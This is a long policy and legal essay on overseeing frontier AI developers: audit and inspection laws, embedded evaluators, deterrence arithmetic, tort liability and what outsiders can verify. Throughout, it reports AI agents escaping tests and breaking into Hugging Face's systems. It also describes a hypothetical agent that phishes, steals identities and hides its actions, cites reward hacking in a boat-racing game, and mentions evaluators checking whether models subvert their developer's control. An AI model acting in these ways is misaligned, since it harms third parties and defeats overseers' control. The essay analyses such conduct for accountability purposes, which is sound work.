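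California has considered a light form of accreditation. The 2025 text of Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. Auditors would not have to pass a test of competence, so being listed would not show that they are competent. SB 53 does not require an audit. Another Californian bill, SB 813, would go further than AB 1405 and link certification to legal protection.

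Of these laws, only the EU's lets officials test a model, and none expressly lets them enter a developer's premises:

| Law | What officials can read | Can officials test the model? | Can officials enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any information needed to assess compliance, on request | Yes, under Article 92 | No |
| California SB 53 | Reports the developer must file; more only by subpoena under other laws | No | No |
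| New York RAISE Act | Registrations and reports | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registrations, reports and the redacted audit | No | No |

A legislature could also let inspectors enter developers' premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but can get one without evidence of a particular violation if they choose workplaces under a neutral plan. The Kill Switch Act would allow on-site inspection only after an emergency order.

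### Access that developers grant voluntarily

Some outside evaluators now have more access to these companies than any American official can demand under the state laws. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

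On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the signatories accepted it as a voluntary statement of principles. A company would therefore not break any law by ignoring it.

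Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* quotes two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

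OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to investigate whether models try to subvert their developer's control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
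- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This is less access than employees get. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

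Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo may therefore know things that no one else can verify. But it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These concessions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" rights, are valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

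Staff also have to be willing to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also relies on developers' consent. It has tested models before release since 2024, including OpenAI's o1, which it examined with its American counterpart. Its technical staff are stronger than those of most regulators, but no British statute obliges developers to give it their models.

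Testing before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator who first sees a model shortly before release cannot prevent an agent from escaping during training.

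### When a penalty outweighs the saving

An evaluator can publish a finding, but only a public authority can attach a penalty to it. The economist Gary Becker gave the basic condition for a penalty to deter in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Suppose a company gains *g* by breaking a rule, the authorities detect and punish the breach with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. On average the breach costs the company *p* × *F*, so a company that cares only about expected profit will comply if

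*p* × *F* > *g*, or equivalently *F* > *g* / *p*.

If skipping a safeguard saves $20 million and the authorities find one breach in four, the penalty must exceed $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25) to deter the breach. The table compares the state penalties with the EU maximum for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters if *p* is 1 in 4 | Detection rate needed to deter a $20 million gain |
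|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California, or a first in New York or Illinois) | $250,000 | Impossible |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | $750,000 | Impossible |
| $1.2 billion (3% of turnover in the EU) | $300 million | Above 1.7% |

One state penalty cannot deter this breach even if the company is certain to be caught, because the maximum penalty is $1 million and the breach saves the company $20 million. To deter it when the chance of detection is one in four, California would have to prove more than 80 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

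The EU's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, since $1.2 billion is a ceiling and the Commission must keep a fine proportionate to the breach. A fine of a tenth of the maximum, $120 million, would deter a developer from breaching the rules to save $20 million only if the Commission caught more than one breach in six. The Commission has been willing to impose large fines under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

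More inspection raises *p*. If the authorities found half of all breaches instead of a quarter, the necessary penalty in the example would fall from $80 million to $40 million. Becker observed that a government can save money by raising the fine and hiring fewer inspectors. But raising the fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence, and a judge may hesitate to ruin a company over a missing log.

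Nobody knows what *p* is for a frontier developer. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If a company can miss an attack by its own agents, an inspector who relies on that company's documents may miss it too.

Becker's condition also applies to concealment. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent in California, its expected fine for that violation is at most $1 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the fine alone gives it no reason to report.

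If *F* is only the fine, the formula leaves out other reasons to comply. Customers and staff may leave after a scandal, and the Commission can take a model off the market. A company with a turnover of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. If a quarter of that came from the EU, the revenue lost to a ban on all its sales there would equal the maximum fine after about 44 days. For a large developer, the threat of withdrawal could well matter more than the fine.

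### Who can inspect, and who pays them

Few people are qualified to examine a frontier developer. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

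Every organisation that receives employee-like access becomes another place from which someone could steal a developer's secrets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from the evaluator METR and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

More money and time should ease the shortage. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, and an experienced security auditor can check firewall rules, access lists and logs without knowing how to train a model. These skills help in checking whether a developer isolated a test, but much less in deciding whether a model deceived its developer.

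A second weakness is that the company usually chooses and pays its examiner. Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

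The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were much less likely to pass a plant that was exceeding pollution limits, and that the plants then polluted less.

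Illinois could copy this design by assigning auditors itself and paying them from fees charged to developers. As passed, the Act bars financial conflicts of interest but has developers hire their own auditors. The comparison with Gujarat is limited because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while two experts may disagree about whether a safety assessment was adequate.

An audit may also check a company against a standard that the company set itself. If a developer's framework allows engineers to open the firewall during tests, the agent can still escape even if an auditor confirms that they followed the procedure. Each detailed promise in the framework also gives the company another way to fail an audit, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

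The Illinois auditor's duty to assess internal controls helps somewhat, because an auditor could report that nobody reviews the firewall exceptions. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would make vague claims easier to expose, but the developer would still choose what to claim. The EU is better placed because the Commission can judge a company against duties in the Act itself.

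### The claim that disclosure takes property

In the United States, a developer can also object that forced disclosure violates the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property for this purpose. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why AI companies are likely to use this argument. Copyright probably does not protect model weights, because a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and patents cover few of the improvements that matter. Companies therefore depend on trade secrets, which lose their legal protection once the public knows them.

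If disclosure destroys the whole value of a secret, a court may treat it as a taking without further inquiry. Otherwise judges apply the test from the 1978 case *Penn Central*. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembles an outright seizure.

There is little precedent. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. xAI made a similar claim in December 2025 against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed.

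The objection is much stronger against publication than against inspection. An official who reads a firewall log in confidence has not made it public, and Illinois lets companies redact the audit reports they publish. But a promise of confidentiality can limit how the government later uses the data. In *Monsanto*, the government had promised to keep pesticide companies' data secret, and the Court held that it could not use the data to approve competitors' products without paying.

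Musser suggests that a law requiring disclosure as a condition of a licence should not promise permanent secrecy. Some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim, but others think the government cannot make a company give up its property to get a licence. Musser's safer suggestion is to let companies claim compensation through arbitration, as the pesticide law did. The Massachusetts law had no such provision, and the court struck down the whole statute.

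States can also argue that they have more freedom to limit property rights when protecting public health or responding to an emergency. That argument is better suited to requiring a report on a dangerous model than a list of training data. Lawmakers can avoid much of the dispute by regulating performance instead of requiring disclosure, as Musser also recommends. For example, a company can obey a limit of 1 gigabyte a day on data leaving its servers without telling the public anything about how it trains its models.

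## Damages after harm

Fines for breaking SB 53 or the EU AI Act go to the authorities, not to the people harmed by the breach. In California, those people cannot sue over a breach of SB 53's safety duties, because only the Attorney General can enforce them. A separate 2025 California law, SB 243, gives people injured by companion chatbots a right to sue. Other victims have to rely on tort law, which judges have mostly developed case by case and which varies somewhat between states.

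The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and he thinks it should remain the main one. Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that developers should pay for the harm their systems do to others, however careful they were.

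### What a victim has to prove

The plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the developer owed a duty to take care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Each of these must be more likely than not.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone has been hurt, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. That can include guarding against other people's crimes. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a developer that stores dangerous model weights.

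A judge decides whether a duty exists, and can refuse to recognise one if liability would do the public too much harm. The plaintiff argues mostly from earlier cases, but showing that the harm was foreseeable also helps. The best evidence of foreseeability is often a risk assessment in the developer's own files.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, lawyers and economists often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the size of the harm, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when

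*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose an open firewall exception gives a test agent a 1 per cent chance of escaping and doing $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20,000. A developer that left the exception open was negligent if closing it would have cost $5,000, but not if it would have cost $50,000.

With several levels of precaution, the test applies to each step. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer that faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of this table follow from his numbers:

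| Programme | Total cost | Risk that remains | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | – | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step costs less than the harm it avoids, so a developer that stopped at the advanced programme would be negligent. But this conclusion depends heavily on the risk estimates, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the comprehensive programme cut the risk by only 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.4, it would avoid $140 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

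Jurors do not normally see the formula. California's standard instruction asks them how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. To answer, they need to know who opened the firewall, what earlier tests had found and whether anyone objected, all of which is in the developer's records. A plaintiff can demand the records through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, but discovery is expensive and the developer will usually try to have the case dismissed first.

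The plaintiff also needs an expert to explain the records to the jury. Many outside specialists used to work for the large AI companies, and Ramakrishnan suspects that a good number still own shares in them. The organisations that test models depend on developers for access, so they could lose their main source of work by testifying against one.

To establish causation, the victim must show that this developer's model did the harm. The developer's logs may be enough to determine this if a customer used the model on the developer's servers, but the developer has no such logs if an attacker downloaded published weights and ran them on his own machine.

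The victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer is accused of skipping a month of testing, the victim has to show that the tests would have found the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it or withheld the model. The obvious evidence is the developer's past test results and how it responded to them. Weil thinks this burden may be impossible for innocent third parties to meet, which is one of his reasons for dropping the fault requirement.

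Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's crew noticed that a sailor was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. He had gone overboard, and the captain made no attempt to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered the shipping company to pay in full. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

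If an agent escaped through a firewall exception and reached someone's server, these cases would help the server's owner, because escape is the risk that makes the exception careless. They help less when the developer skipped a general safety test that might have found some other problem. In California, at least, a 2025 statute, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defence that the model acted on its own.

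A claim over an escaped agent could fail for lack of the required damage. Suppose the agent deletes nothing, and the company's $2 million loss consists of investigators' fees, new passwords and lost working days. Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage the computer or impair how it works. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional intrusion, but the developer did not intend this one.

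Ramakrishnan concludes that such a victim currently recovers nothing under tort law, even if the developer was plainly careless and the facts are undisputed. He proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cover agents whose actions would be serious crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Without this change, victims would bear what may well be the most common cost of an agent's escape. A victim company can document its own spending, though it may need the developer's logs to learn what the agent copied.

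### Claims that do not depend on fault

Products liability makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product. A product's design can be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits, or, in some states, because it is less safe than consumers expect. The risk-benefit test is close to the test for negligence, so products liability is less strict than its reputation suggests.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In litigation over social media, a federal judge in California accepted that some features of the platforms could be products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products.

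Even if all courts agreed that models are products, the rule would apply only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover stolen weights, a copy lent to an outside tester, a model that the developer uses only internally, or an agent that escapes from a test. Ramakrishnan also worries that California's standard jury instruction would focus jurors on the wrong question, because it has them consider an alternative design. Training finds a model's weights by trial and error, and the real fault may be that a human reviewer ignored a warning.

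Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers work such as blasting with explosives. Whoever does the blasting pays for the physical harm it causes, however carefully they set the charges. Courts reserve the rule for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. They have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. Ramakrishnan adds that powerful models will become common as more companies learn to build them, which would further weaken the case for applying the rule to AI developers.

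These objections are less convincing for hacking tests, because the developer runs the agent itself and few companies run such tests on frontier models. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that the tests carry a high risk of physical harm, and a break-in that costs money without hurting anyone does not help show that.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. Some scholars would treat a model as the employee. But software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so a court would have to invent a standard of conduct for it. It is unclear whether that standard should compare the model with a careful person or with other models. Ramakrishnan expects many judges to think this extension of vicarious liability is too large a step.

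A legislature could make developers liable for some harms that their AI agents cause. Weil, who helped to design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the victims could recover damages from the developer if they proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

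Many torts depend on the wrongdoer's intent, and people disagree about whether a model can intend anything. The bill would let a judge or jury infer a state of mind from the model's behaviour, as they would from a person's, unless the developer rebutted the inference. Courts could then decide a case without settling that disagreement, and victims would not have to prove what happened inside the developer's company.

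### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot earns its developer $5 million, gives patients health benefits worth another $50 million, and causes $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains a net $35 million. Under strict liability the developer loses $15 million and withdraws the chatbot, but under negligence it keeps the chatbot running.

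The same pressure would affect individual answers. Users who ask for the safe dose of a common medicine usually have a good reason, but a few will use the answer to hurt themselves. A developer that had to pay in every such case would train its model to give too little information. Weil replies that governments should subsidise beneficial AI and leave the liability rule strict. Ramakrishnan rightly points out that a general subsidy does not help here, because the developer still saves money each time the model refuses to answer. Nobody is likely to design a subsidy for each kind of question.

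Misuse is another strong argument for a negligence standard. A model that teaches programming well will teach some people who go on to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Few would want the developer to pay for every such theft. Under that standard, a court can ask whether the developer ignored signs that the user was a criminal.

Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle to prove negligence, and his malfunction doctrine is meant to help them. It builds on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone. For example, a passer-by hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window does not have to identify who dropped it.

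Normally a judge will end a case before it reaches the jury if the plaintiff has no evidence of a breach. Under the malfunction doctrine, the model's behaviour would be enough evidence for the case to reach the jury. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could apply the doctrine when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or violates a clear safety expectation. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would qualify. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

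The doctrine would not apply to a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, or to a model that does what a malicious user asks. Hacking tests are an awkward case, because the developer has told the agent to break into machines, and a human tester who attacked the wrong company's server by honest mistake might not be a criminal. In such a case, a court would do better to rely on the safety expectation, because people do not expect a developer's test agent to get into their database.

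No court has to adopt any of this. The doctrine also deals only with breach, so a company whose only loss was cleanup costs would need the wider duty of care as well.

### The case for strict liability

Weil thinks the negligence standard is too narrow. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, checking whether they used established safety techniques but not whether they should have built such a capable system at all.

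In later work that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says negligence has "no purchase" on behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

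That is useful but limited evidence. Most of the suits he cites are about chatbots and suicide, a danger developers had long known about. A developer whose agent did something nobody had imagined would have more reason to try the defence. A jury would also probably blame a company more readily for selling a dangerous model than for training and testing one.

Weil's best argument is that a developer has too little reason to protect people who never dealt with it unless it must pay for the damage they suffer. Customers who dislike a product can leave or ask for their money back, but the owner of a server that someone else's agent breaks into has no such leverage.

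For these victims, the two proposals are more similar than they sound. Under Weil's rule, the owner wins by showing what the agent did. Under the malfunction doctrine, the same evidence gets the owner to a jury, but the owner bears the loss if the developer persuades the jury that it isolated the test with reasonable care. Weil's rule is better here. The developer chose to run the test and could have bought insurance, while the owner had no say in it, and making developers pay for escapes would not make chatbots refuse medical questions. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious behaviour. His strongest remaining objection does not apply to a $2 million break-in, because it concerns companies that face bankruptcy anyway and so have little reason to limit the damage.

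### Punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen

Neither rule can make a developer pay a trillion dollars in damages if it doesn't have the money. In a longer article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of such harm before it happens, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but no insurer would cover the full $1 trillion. Suppose the flaw also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a minor accident. If the court in the minor case adds $2 billion to the ordinary compensation, the developer's expected extra cost is $2 billion ÷ 20, or $100 million. The developer then has a reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the flaw, and a large developer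 could pay the $2 billion.

The arithmetic is sound, but American law is a serious obstacle to such an award. Courts normally award punitive damages only for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, and a developer can create a large risk without being reckless. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be 200 times that. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these problems by enacting the charge as a civil penalty.

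The jury would also need to know the odds of the disaster. If the odds were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award would be $20 million, a hundredth as much. Weil argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because courts act only after real injuries. But with punitive damages of this kind, jurors would have to settle that disagreement themselves. The method is also useless if no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

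### The EU's new product rules

Europeans have been able to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products since 1985 (European Commission, *Liability for defective products*). The EU revised these rules in Directive 2024/2853 but kept liability strict. A claimant must prove a defect and a causal link to the damage (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026).

American courts are still divided over whether software is a product. Under the Directive, software is a product, including AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. Manufacturers also remain responsible after the sale for defects in updates they control, for weak cybersecurity and for failing to supply necessary patches. Courts will consider how a product may continue to learn after release when they judge whether it is defective. Victims can be compensated for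 medically recognised psychological harm, which American negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances.

The rules on evidence may matter most in practice. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. This is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European countries have no equivalent of American discovery.

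The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine but is stronger than his basic version, because the manufacturer loses if it does not rebut it.

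The Directive will be much more useful to a teenager harmed by a chatbot than to a company hacked by an AI agent. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, because only individuals can claim and the rules do not cover data that a business uses solely for its work. A model that has only run in its developer's tests has also probably not been placed on the market.

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older models stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Developers replace their models so often that few models in use should remain under the old rules for long.

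National parliaments cause more delay. Member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and in June only Hungary had done so. Jones Day counted published drafts in ten others, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and found that some departed from the Directive's wording, although it allows very little variation. More states have probably acted since. In a country that has missed the deadline, a victim cannot use the Directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

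### The first lawsuits and the Senate

The early American suits are about chatbots that talked to vulnerable people. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case and held that the chatbot was a product. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and four related ones, as Ramakrishnan records. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

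The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google product, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly, that the model had passed tests on users' mental health, and that Raine had been mentally ill before he used it. If a jury hears the case, it will have to decide whether the testing was careful enough and whether the chatbot caused Raine's death.

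The Raine family's complaint also bears on the choice between negligence and strict liability. One argument for negligence is that it makes plaintiffs uncover evidence of how a company behaved, which they might not need to do under strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks victims will look for that evidence anyway, because proof of bad conduct raises the damages a jury awards.

A suit filed in December 2025 is closer to Weil's concern for third parties because it involves harm to someone who had not chosen to use ChatGPT. The plaintiff, First County Bank, alleges that the chatbot confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her.

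Congress may change the rules before the courts settle them. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on products liability principles. On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

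A federal right to sue could help the owner of a hacked server more than any of the state laws, but only if Congress let companies recover cleanup costs. A statute that copied products liability unchanged would cover neither those costs nor agents that their developers had never sold. The AI LEAD Act faces the same January deadline as the two kill-switch bills.

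## What an outsider can verify about a model

Officials who fine a developer and victims who sue one must both prove facts that the developer knows far better than they do. The table ranks six claims a developer may have to prove, from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A required document exists | The document and its date | Whether its contents are true |
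| Staff followed a procedure | Approvals, change records, testimony | Steps that nobody recorded |
| The chips are in a certain place and did a certain amount of computing | Signal delays, signed reports, invoices, power bills | What the computing was for |
| Customers are getting a particular model | A signed fingerprint, or statistical tests of the answers | Occasional substitution |
| The model did certain things in certain runs | Logs | Missing entries, and what the behaviour meant |
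| The model will behave safely in conditions it has not yet met | Test results | Almost everything |

Anyone with a web browser can check that a framework exists. Checking that the company follows a procedure takes more work, because the evidence is in the company's own records. For example, if two engineers must approve every firewall exception, an auditor can compare the approvals with the firewall's change history, and any change without both approvals is a breach. But the auditor can't tell whether the second engineer read the request before approving it.

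It is easier to establish where chips are than how much computing they have done. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second need about 116 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If invoices show that a company has that many chips, a 60-day training run cannot have crossed the threshold unless the company also had chips elsewhere. After a 200-day run, an inspector cannot tell from the invoices whether the company crossed the threshold or left the chips idle half the time.

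A regulator that has tested one model also needs to know whether customers are getting the same one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy and a model from a different family. An outsider normally sees only the answers, and honest companies run the same model with different settings, so one odd answer is weak evidence of a substitution.

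*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that detects substitute models using only the text of a service's answers. It raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a service answered a tenth of its requests with a substitute model, the test detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

A test with those error rates is good enough to choose whom to inspect, but not to fine anyone. If 50 of 1,000 services cheated, it would flag about 35 of them along with about 66 honest ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged services would be honest. The services in the study were also running Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights are public, so a tester can keep a reference copy. Outsiders have no such copy of a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*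 (2026) similarly says that many auditing methods assume access that outside auditors of commercial services do not have.

Logs can show which commands an agent issued and which addresses it contacted in a particular run, but they seldom show whether it meant to deceive anyone.

### Why nobody can certify future behaviour

A bank that wants its software to refuse withdrawals above $500 has a programmer write that rule, and an auditor can find the line of code. A developer that wants a model to refuse to help with burglary trains it on examples and rewards it for refusing. This training slightly changes a vast set of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that contain the rule or show that the rule has no exceptions.

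Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) conclude in *When Code Isn't Law* that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit AI systems such as language models against regulations, because the systems' behaviour emerges unpredictably from training rather than from intentional design. An aircraft inspector can check a wing against the load its designers calculated, but there is no such calculation for a language model.

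Even the target the developer trains towards can be wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to collect points by going round in circles and never finished the race. An auditor who checked it against its reward would have found excellent performance.

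Some of this has changed since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can compare a model's answers with them. But these documents are in ordinary English and leave much open to interpretation, and training makes a model more likely to follow them without guaranteeing that it will. Evaluators can also sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, which gives them more evidence than the answer alone. Even so, nobody can work out from a model's weights what it will do next.

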